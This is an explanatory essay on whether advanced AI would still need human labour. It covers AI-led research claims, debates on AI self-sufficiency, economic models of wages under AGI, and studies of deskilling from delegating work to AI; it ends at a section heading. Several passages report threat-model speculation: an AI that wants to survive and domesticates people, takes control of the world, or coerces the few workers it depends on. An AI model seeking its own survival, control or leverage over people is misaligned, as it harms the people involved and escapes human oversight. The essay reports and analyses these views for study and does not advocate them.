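AI research is where machines have gone furthest towards directing work that improves machines. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but said that "people still set our research priorities". The same month, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

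In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads". The share rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People supervise this work, and Claude can lead a piece of research without deciding what the company should study.

Both companies are reporting on themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Their incentives are also mixed, since investors like to hear that AI is speeding up research, while regulators and the public may prefer to hear that people are in charge. The change from 1 to 26 percent is large enough to suggest a real trend, but the exact figures are less reliable.

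Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, but the failure suggests that being able to carry out every step of a project is not enough to produce research that experts accept.

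In all these cases people had already chosen the questions or priorities, so the evidence can't show how badly AI would do if they hadn't. A laboratory could test this by giving an AI a budget, letting it choose its own research programme for a year, and comparing the results with those of a programme chosen by people. Someone would first have to decide what counts as a better result, and the experiment's funders would probably want to make that decision.

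## Whether machines would still need human work

Even an AI that chose its own research would run on chips and electricity that people produce. If everyone who maintains power grids and data centres stayed at home, every AI system would probably stop within weeks. That will remain true until machines can do the physical work. Even then, people might have jobs, because machines able to do every job may not have the capacity to do all of them at once.

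### Keeping the chips running

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test of this dependence. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She counts the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support the AI systems as part of the population.

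To survive at first, the machines would only have to repair the power supply, the buildings and each other. They could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but those gains would run out. To grow further, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. Over centuries they would also have to find new materials, cope with their own pollution and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids. Cotra thinks this would require science far beyond what people now know.

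Her test covers the machinery in place as well as the AI's abilities. An AI that knew how to run power stations would still fail if people had been running them and there were too few robots to take over. By Baldwin's standard this is the right kind of test, because machines that lost half their data centres in the first month but then rebuilt them would pass.

In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares what an industry would lose without its people and without its machines. The harvest would fall by 100 percent if nobody could do farm work, because the tractors would sit idle, and probably by well over 90 percent if farmers lost their machines instead. She calls machines "adequate" in an industry once they can produce anything at all without people. They reach "parity" when losing them would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output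 would rise if the people left. Chess programs have reached supremacy, since a human partner can only slow them down. Cotra thinks AI is close to adequacy in AI research, but expects adequacy to take longer in chip and electricity production.

Until machines can maintain themselves, an AI that wanted to survive would have a reason not to kill everyone. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that any AI clever enough to want to survive would realise that without people, squirrels would chew through its cables and its cooling fans would break. It concludes that AI is more likely to domesticate people than to exterminate them. But depending on people for repairs would also give such an AI a reason to build repair robots. Cotra thinks an AI could take control of the world while it still needed people for some physical work.

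### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the two agreed on what the machines would have to do but not on how hard it would be.

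Lee bases his forecast largely on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots already worked well, and Starship has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held them back. He expects another 10 to 20 years between the first robot that matches a human body and the hundred million or billion affordable ones that would replace human workers.

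Lee thinks no such robot exists yet, partly because human hands are hard to match. Picking something up without crushing it takes the right amount of force, which people judge using the many touch sensors in their hands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack sensors that can record what a hand feels, which would leave robots without the data to learn from. Other sensors might compensate, as laser and radar do for the limits of cameras on self-driving cars. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful.

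Lee also worries about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. To keep ten million robots in service, factories would have to replace or overhaul a million a year if each lasted ten years, but 520 million a year if each lasted a week.

Humanoid robots are still rare. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Businesses installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024. Many of the humanoids weren't doing productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to collect training data.

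Sales are growing quickly, though. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research's estimate that more than 22,000 humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than triple the number a year earlier. The two firms expect 50,000 to 60,000 for the whole year. The federation's count leaves out consumer and military robots, so it isn't directly comparable with these estimates.

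Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million humanoid robots a year by 2030, which implies growth of about 70 percent a year. If no robot wore out, the world would have a hundred million of them in about twelve years at that rate, or about ten if production doubled every year. Manufacturing alone therefore doesn't rule out a date close to Cotra's, but a hundred million robots that had poor hands and wore out quickly would not replace human workers. Lee agrees that production is fairly predictable once it takes off, and says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he is wrong.

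Cotra also thinks AI might be able to do without robots. A very capable AI could direct laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even with good robots, an AI might not know how to run a chip plant. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because the workers had tacit knowledge, which they used but never wrote down. Thousands of workers in Taiwan, for example, know that a particular machine needs certain settings to avoid a certain problem.

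Cotra gives two answers. Automating this work would be profitable, so companies could train AI on it while the experts are still doing it. Or AI could become so good at learning that it would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first answer avoids Lee's problem, since the knowledge would pass to the machines before anyone disappeared. The second is harder to rely on, because a wafer spends weeks or months in a plant, so each experiment would be slow.

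The first answer depends on companies having enough reason to automate. Lee doubts that replacing a chip plant's workers would save much more than their salaries, and expects that most routine tasks are already automated. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can produce, so anything that helps the company build plants faster would be very profitable. Lee agrees about the demand, but thinks a shortage of experts may be limiting new plants, and experts' knowledge is the hardest part to automate.

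Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that chips also depend on thousands of other products, and that companies may have much less reason to automate a small supplier of parts or ore. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of that work, just as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and write code from one broad body of training data. If every supplier needed its own specialised machines, her ten-year forecast would look much less likely.

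### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Machines could run most of an economy long before they could do without people. Cotra describes AI systems that rely on unskilled workers who wear head-mounted cameras and take instructions from the AI through earpieces. The AI would have any special knowledge the work required. Lee thinks this arrangement could be technically possible a decade or more before AI could be fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

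Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI economy would need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly everything and leave the rest to a few thousand people. Lee first suggested tens of millions of people, then said he wasn't sure whether the answer was millions or hundreds of millions. He expects robots to do 95 to 99 percent of the work in many jobs, with a person nearby for the rest, such as someone at a copper mine in Chile who steps in when a robot gets stuck.

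Suppose an AI economy has ten million jobs, and robots do 99 percent of the work in each. If all the jobs were in one city, 100,000 people could do the remaining 1 percent by moving from job to job. If the jobs were spread over a million remote sites, and each site needed someone on hand, it would take a million people, who would spend most of their time waiting. Managing with Cotra's few thousand people would require robots that almost never got stuck or that could travel to help each other.

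Nobody seems to have counted how many people AI depends on today. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like researchers to map every step from mine to data centre and track how the number of people needed falls. She thinks the difference between a million people and a thousand matters a great deal, because an AI that needed only a thousand could more easily coerce or win over that many.

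James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that living things help keep the Earth habitable, argued in *Novacene* (2019) that intelligent machines would want to preserve life because it keeps the planet cool enough for them, as well as for us, while the Sun slowly gets hotter. Even if he was right, machines would rely mainly on forests and plankton, which do much more of the cooling than people do. The Sun also brightens by only about 1 percent every hundred million years, so machines would have plenty of time to build sunshades or leave Earth.

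### When labour and computing add up

Even if machines could do every job, people might still do some of them, because computing would be limited. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing. For physical work, he counts energy along with computing and assumes that AI can control whatever machines it needs.

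In his model, people or computers can do any task. The amount of work done on a task is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is computing, and α is the computing it takes to replace one unit of labour. If α is 5 for an hour of bookkeeping, then 20 units of computing do the work of four hours. Tasks that seem to need a human touch, such as therapy, have a high α, because an AI might need a great deal of computing to make up for not being human.

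Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary tasks. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. His examples of likely bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without an increase in supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and customer support. He suggests academic economics may be supplementary too.

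As computing grows, AI eventually takes on every bottleneck task. If only people produced energy, for example, its supply would stop growing and hold back everything else, so it would be worth using computing to produce energy as well. People can still work alongside the AI, and they may remain the only ones doing some supplementary tasks.

Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, labour and computing add together. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is

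Y = A(Q + H),

where H is the computing it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Suppose that human labour is worth 100 units of computing and that A is 1. The table shows what happens as computing grows.

| Computing | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9.1% |
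| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1.0% |

In Restrepo's AGI economy, labour's share of income is also the share of output that would disappear if everybody stopped working. That isn't true when labour and computing multiply. If output were the square root of labour times computing, for example, labour would still earn 50 percent of income with 100 units of each, but output would fall to zero without it. Restrepo argues that this is closer to our present situation, because the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in his AGI economy "we would not be missed".

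His figures suggest this is a long way off. He puts the computing power of a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and that of all the world's computers at about 10^21. By these estimates, eight billion brains have thousands to millions of times the computing power of all existing computers. The world's computing power would have to double about 20 to 30 times before labour's share fell to 1 percent. It would take fewer doublings if AI could do a job with much less computing than a brain uses, which is likely for at least some jobs.

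Science would also depend less on people. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances, so in standard growth models, progress eventually depends on having more researchers and therefore more people. If AI can do all the research, progress depends on computing instead, and Restrepo finds that output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as computing, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and computing grows by 20 percent a year, output grows by 30 percent a year, even if the population is shrinking.

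### What happens to wages

In the table, labour's share falls from 50 to 1 percent, but total wages don't change, because workers earn the value of the computing they save, and that value stays the same. People doing supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them with AI, because otherwise it would pay to do so.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI, where they could work and produce as they had before. If the AI economy paid them less than they could produce there, everyone would gain from letting them leave. Competitive markets would already have made any such improvement, so workers in the AI economy can't be earning less.

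This result applies to total wages, so some workers could still lose. It also compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing, rather than with today's. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would help workers. They point to evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. In Restrepo's own model, people whose skills are the last obstacle to automation can earn a large premium for a time, then lose it suddenly when AI learns the work. If computing is scarce, the change is gradual, because there isn't enough of it to automate everything at once.

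The proof also assumes that only labour and computing are scarce. A zone without AI would need farmland, and if AI companies wanted the same land for solar panels, the zone's workers might not be able to afford it. Restrepo acknowledges this, but argues that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and income from land combined would still rise. That would help people who own land, but not those who have only their labour to sell.

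Thompson and colleagues think other scarce materials, such as rare earths, could also limit growth, and that more computing would not remove those limits. They also question whether AI can replace every kind of worker. People watch athletes partly because they are human, so a faster machine would not replace them. But they admit that this may not matter much for growth. An economy could keep growing without AI athletes if AI could do enough of the other work, so sport might give some people jobs without making the economy depend on them.

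Their stronger objection concerns how fast computing will grow, which Restrepo takes as given. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they are subject to the same physical limits. Better software has helped more. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms for training language models were worth a 22,000-fold increase in computing, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient chips. They also cite a study of visual tasks that AI could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Those estimates predate the latest AI systems, but the general point still holds, since a company has no reason to replace a worker until the machine costs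 less.

### The tasks that hold everything else back

Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what happens if some tasks resist automation for a long time, or forever. They call these tasks "weak links" because they limit total output. A builder with unlimited free bricks and one electrician can't finish houses faster than the electrician can wire them.

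How much a weak link matters depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If AI could do an unlimited amount of the work that now accounts for a share s of the economy, while everything else stayed the same, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

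Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI does unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, output rises by less than 20 percent. At 0.5 it rises by 50 percent, and at 0.75 it more than triples. The gain depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows precisely, but even the largest of these gains is far from endless growth.

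If 5 percent of tasks could never be automated, unlimited output of all the others would raise total output about 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks. Computers would become so plentiful that almost all income would go to workers. Restrepo reaches the opposite result by changing one assumption, that machines cannot do the last few essential tasks.

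Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten or rewiring a renovated building. An economy that serves people needs all three, but an economy of machines would need only the electrical work. Weak links like these could therefore protect human jobs as long as people were the customers, without making machines equally dependent on people.

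The historical evidence is suggestive but uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if it had automated no new tasks after 1950. They got their measure of how many tasks companies automated each year from ChatGPT's Deep Research. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's figure, the minimum gap between how fast machines and workers improved falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the evidence.

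In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues past trends. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Growth in their fastest scenario reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, but Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects at least 30 percent because they think automation will come sooner. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that harm could arrive before the benefits, because speeding up one link adds little, while breaking one, for example by hacking the financial system, can do great damage.

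### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Comparative advantage gives economists another reason to expect people to keep working even if AI becomes better than them at everything. People and machines both do best by concentrating on the work where they give up the least by not doing other work. Noah Smith, who accepts that AI may become better at everything, makes this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion, and he applies the same idea to human goals.

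In his example, a unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour, and we can suppose she can't do engineering. The two produce $1,000 between them if the AI sees the patient, but $2,200 if she sees the patient and the AI does the engineering. So it makes sense to hire her even though the AI is five times better at her job.

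This works because computing is limited and people don't need any of it to think. Smith doesn't expect cheaper computing to change that, because a richer society will also want more from its AI, so there will still be a better use for each unit. Restrepo's model partly supports him, because in it a unit of computing never becomes worthless, however much computing there is.

But comparative advantage determines only which jobs people do, not whether those jobs pay enough to live on. Suppose a bookkeeper's work saves an AI company $40 of computing a day, and her food and rent cost $25 a day. Then AI companies start bidding for the electricity and land she relies on, and her living costs rise to $60. The company still gains by hiring her for less than $40 a day, so she still has a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, but she can't live on that wage.

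Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that workers' wages in general could fall that low if AGI can do all their jobs and something essential stays scarce. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers with horses, which people still keep for pleasure, though in far smaller numbers than before the car. Smith writes that horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but the land for their stables and the time it took to look after them had become more valuable for other purposes.

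In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, Steve Newman replied to Smith that human work might sometimes not be worth having even for free. Nobody would choose a human surgeon if AI surgeons had a higher success rate, and for many jobs an AI could finish the work before anyone had explained it to a person. One of Newman's readers objected that people could make up for lower quality by charging less, but that works only up to a point. If an AI can turn $50 of cloth into a $100 coat and a human tailor can only turn it into a $40 coat, the tailor's work would lose $10 even if he charged nothing. Newman also expects the remaining human jobs to change too fast for many people to retrain.

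*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues, more hopefully, that human labor will keep some value because people, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive, and because they own the AI and can spend its profits on things other people make. But it concedes that comparative advantage guarantees only that people will have work, not that the work will pay enough to buy food. This also depends on who owns the AI. People with a large enough stake could live without a wage, but those with no stake would need the owners to want something only a person could provide.

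Smith thinks computing will probably stay scarce for reasons that don't affect people's supply of energy, such as the cost of chip plants, which he says doubles every four years. But if energy became the only limit, AI could outbid people for it. Newman points out that Smith relies on governments to step in in that case, which is a political claim rather than an economic one. Smith now says his argument can be read as a case for laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy people need.

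## How people lose skills and shared knowledge when they delegate

Even where machines do nearly all the work, people often still have to take over when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this gets harder as machines improve. An operator who only watches an automatic plant gets little practice running it by hand, so her skill fades. Yet she has to take over mainly when the plant is behaving strangely, which is when she needs the most skill.

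More reliable machines make this loss of skill worse. An operator whose equipment fails every week gets about fifty chances a year to practise dealing with it. If it fails once in ten years, she may have no experience of handling a failure when one happens.

Bainbridge wrote about industrial processes, but AI now also helps people diagnose diseases, write essays and program computers. Researchers have begun to measure how handing over this work affects people's skills.

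### Doctors and pilots who stop practising

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used AI to spot these growths did without it. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the study covered four Polish centres that introduced the AI in late 2021.

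Before doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. After they had started using it, their detection rate when working without it was 22.4 percent, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

Differences in age and sex don't seem to explain the drop. After adjusting for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower, which corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 to about 21.5 percent. The adjustment matters because adenomas are much more common in older patients, so a younger group could have produced the same drop.

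However, the study did not assign doctors to AI at random, and something else may have changed at the centres over the same months. The researchers stressed this limit, according to Scimex. There is also contrary evidence in a study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes as "a reassuring signal" about this kind of AI. Many trials have also found that doctors detect more adenomas while the AI is on, so patients may gain overall as long as it works.

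The Polish result shows sensitivity more clearly than dependence. If the doctors could get back to 28 percent after a few weeks of practice without AI, they would not depend on it in Baldwin's sense.

The evidence on pilots is harder to interpret. Park, Kim and Han (2026) report in *The enrichment paradox* that after long use of autopilots, 38 percent of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness (keeping track of what the aircraft is doing). They say pilots kept their manual skills well and lost mainly the mental skills that automation had taken over completely. But the paper they cite for the 38 percent, by Casner and Schooler, is about what pilots think about in flight.

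Park and colleagues also treat a 38 percent failure rate as a 38 percent loss of skill, which doesn't follow. Suppose pilots' scores average 85 with a standard deviation of 5, and the pass mark is 70. Nearly everyone passes. If the average falls to 71.5, about 38 percent fail, although the average score has fallen by only 16 percent.

### Students and programmers who are still learning

Relying on AI can cause experienced doctors to lose a skill and may prevent beginners from ever acquiring it. Bastani and colleagues let high-school students use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. After four 90-minute sessions, those students scored 17 percent lower on an exam without AI than students who had practised on their own, according to Park and colleagues. A version that gave hints instead of answers did less harm. Park and colleagues say it eliminated the deficit, while Liu, Christian and colleagues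 (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, say it only reduced the deficit.

Liu and colleagues ran randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some could ask GPT-5 for help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had had access to the AI solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

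Part of that gap came from the study's design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second trial by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71 percent against 77), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

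How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. Those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the 77 percent solved by people who never had access. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People who had access but said they didn't use it solved 89 percent. Not using the AI is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

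Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar trial with programmers. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them, and let half use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 17 percent lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent over 30 percent of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

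InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. Apparently, even experienced programmers can finish a task with AI without learning the tool they used.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and found six ways of using the assistant. Three involved real thought, such as asking it to explain a concept, and developers who used these averaged between 65 and 86 percent on the quiz. Developers who used the other three averaged between 24 and 39 percent. The highest scores came from people who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. These averages are rough because only 26 people were spread over the six patterns, but they are consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings on hints and answers.

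Both trials tested people straight after they had used the AI. They may have mostly measured missed practice, since someone who copies 11 answers has solved fewer fraction problems than someone who worked them out. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Barcaui (2025) in which students who had used AI for coursework did worse for longer. To find out whether such losses are reversible, researchers would have to let people practise without AI for a while and then test them again.

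A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members forget it, because experienced people retire and beginners don't replace them. If careers last 40 years and a profession stops training newcomers, it loses about 2.5 percent of its original experts each year and half of them in twenty years. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that companies may not notice this, because AI keeps producing plausible work while they hire fewer apprentices. He offers no measurements of his own, but he cites a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI while believing it had made them faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them.

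### Two equations for skill and delegation

Park and colleagues built a model to predict when such losses become permanent. Its first equation describes skill:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is people's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and D is the share of tasks they delegate. The first term of the equation is learning, at a rate set by α. People learn faster when they do more of the work themselves (1 − D) and have more skill to build on (H + ε), but they slow down as they near full skill (1 − H). Because ε is 0.01 rather than 0, people who have lost all their skill can still relearn it. The second term is forgetting, at a rate set by β, and people forget faster when they delegate more.

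The second equation describes delegation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's ability, measured on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also copy each other, so each person delegates more as the population's average level of delegation, D̄, rises, and δ sets the strength of this effect.

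As long as K is below 1, this system has two stable states. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing, and in the other, they have no skill and delegate everything. Which state they end up in depends on where they start.

Suppose K is 0.9, γ and δ are both 0.5, and everyone behaves alike. Delegation then grows whenever 0.5(K − H) + 0.5D is positive. If people start with a skill (H) of 0.8 and delegate 10 percent of their work (D = 0.1), the sum is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so they delegate more and practise less. If they start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2 percent, the sum is −0.025 + 0.01 = −0.015, so they take work back from the AI.

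Park and colleagues simulated 100 people, with some random variation, to find out how good AI has to be before skill collapses. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when AI capability (K) was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They put the threshold at about 0.85.

They then required the simulated people to do some of their tasks without AI, with K at 0.9.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Average skill that remains |
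|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that requiring 20 percent practice, or one day in a five-day week, preserves 92 percent more skill than requiring none. They also write that this preserves most human capability, but their own figure is less than a third of full skill. Skill rises above 0.5, the level they treat as resilient, only with 40 percent practice. Breakdowns have a similar effect in the model because they force people to practise. If the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, skill rises from 0.13 to 0.35.

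### Problems with the 0.85 threshold

The threshold depends heavily on how the simulation begins. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them. In a supplementary analysis without random variation, people start with a skill of 0.95 and almost no delegation, and they keep nearly all their skill at every K below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold in the main simulation to random fluctuations, but the arithmetic above suggests that the starting point matters too. Their tests of the threshold vary five other quantities but not the starting point.

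They also claim that AI has already crossed the threshold. To estimate K, they divided each AI model's scores on four tests by the scores of human experts and capped the result at 1. The tests covered general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. The average was 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025.

By then, GPT-4.1 had reached the cap on two of these four tests, so the average had little room to rise however much better the next model was. Kirgis and colleagues' test of AI research agents also suggests that a model can score high on an exam without being able to do the job. Park and colleagues accept that their values of K are upper bounds, and they call the threshold, which nobody has yet observed, a hypothesis that follows from the model.

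Their main test against data uses PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds' school performance. They fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and it accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation with only three adjustable numbers. But they had no data on how much schoolwork students delegated (D), so they used each country's internet adoption instead. Anything else that spread through these countries at a similar pace might fit equally well. The data also end in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year.

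The average score across OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022. About 60 percent of the fall came in the last four years, which included the pandemic. Park and colleagues note that the decline began before the pandemic and don't claim to have shown that technology caused it. The fit also leaves out the second equation, which contains the AI's ability and produces the threshold.

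Park and colleagues estimated forgetting separately for four activities, each from a single measurement. For colonoscopy, they converted a 21 percent drop over 12 weeks into a loss of 2 percent a week. If that continued, the Polish doctors would find adenomas in only about 10 percent of patients after a year. One measurement can't show whether a decline continues or levels off, and they concede that such estimates don't test the model.

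### How long recovery would take

*The enrichment paradox* claims that lost skill is practically impossible to recover, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain it.

The first equation makes it possible to check this. If people stop delegating completely, D is zero, the forgetting term disappears and only learning remains:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

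Solving this for people who start with no skill gives the time they need to reach any level H:

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)].

With ε at 0.01, someone starting with no skill takes about 4.6/α to reach half of full skill. Park and colleagues instead give a timescale of 1/(αε), or 100/α, which is about 22 times longer. At the α of 0.05 in their simulations, they state a recovery time of about 2,000 time units, but their own equation gives 92. The longer figure doesn't account for people learning faster as they gain skill. Someone with 1 percent of full skill learns nearly twice as fast as someone with none. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a recovery time of 77.8 units, which is what the equation gives for people who start with 1 percent.

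How long this is in years depends on α, but Park and colleagues don't state its unit. The table assumes α is a rate per year.

| Learning rate α | Years from no skill to half of full skill |
|---|---|
| 0.013 (fitted to school scores) | 352 |
| 0.05 (used in the simulations) | 92 |
| 0.3 | 15 |

The fitted rate in the first row, 0.013, probably describes how slowly national averages change. It can't describe how people learn. On the model's scale, the average 15-year-old in 2003 had a mathematical skill of 0.64, and a child who started from nothing would need almost 400 years to reach that level at the fitted rate. To reach it in 15 years, she would need a rate of about 0.34, which is close to the last row.

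The same fit gives a very low forgetting rate of 0.004. If that is also a yearly rate, people would lose only about 4 percent of their skill over ten years of complete delegation. Neither fitted number supports the claim that a decade of delegation takes centuries to undo.

Fifteen years may still be too optimistic for a whole society, because children learn from teachers who have the skill. If nobody had it any more, people would have to relearn it from books and trial and error, as in Lee's example of a chip industry that loses all its workers. In the model, ε represents what is left to learn from. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 roughly halves the recovery time, so a few remaining experts and good records could make a large difference. An AI that had taken over a skill could also teach it, as long as the AI was still running.

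### Fewer questions in public

Delegation can also reduce how much people share what they learn. Programmers used to post puzzling errors on Stack Overflow, a public site where other programmers answered questions. The next person with the same error could find the answer by searching, and companies could collect it to train language models.

In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions asked on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted (Del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024). *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the decline has continued. A study cited in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) found that people also read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

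Kallel and El Louadi warn that a fall in public questions doesn't prove that people know less. They may be doing the same reasoning in private chats or on their companies' internal sites. Some of the missing questions were probably repeats, and losing those would matter much less than losing the first report of a new fault.

### When shared knowledge could collapse

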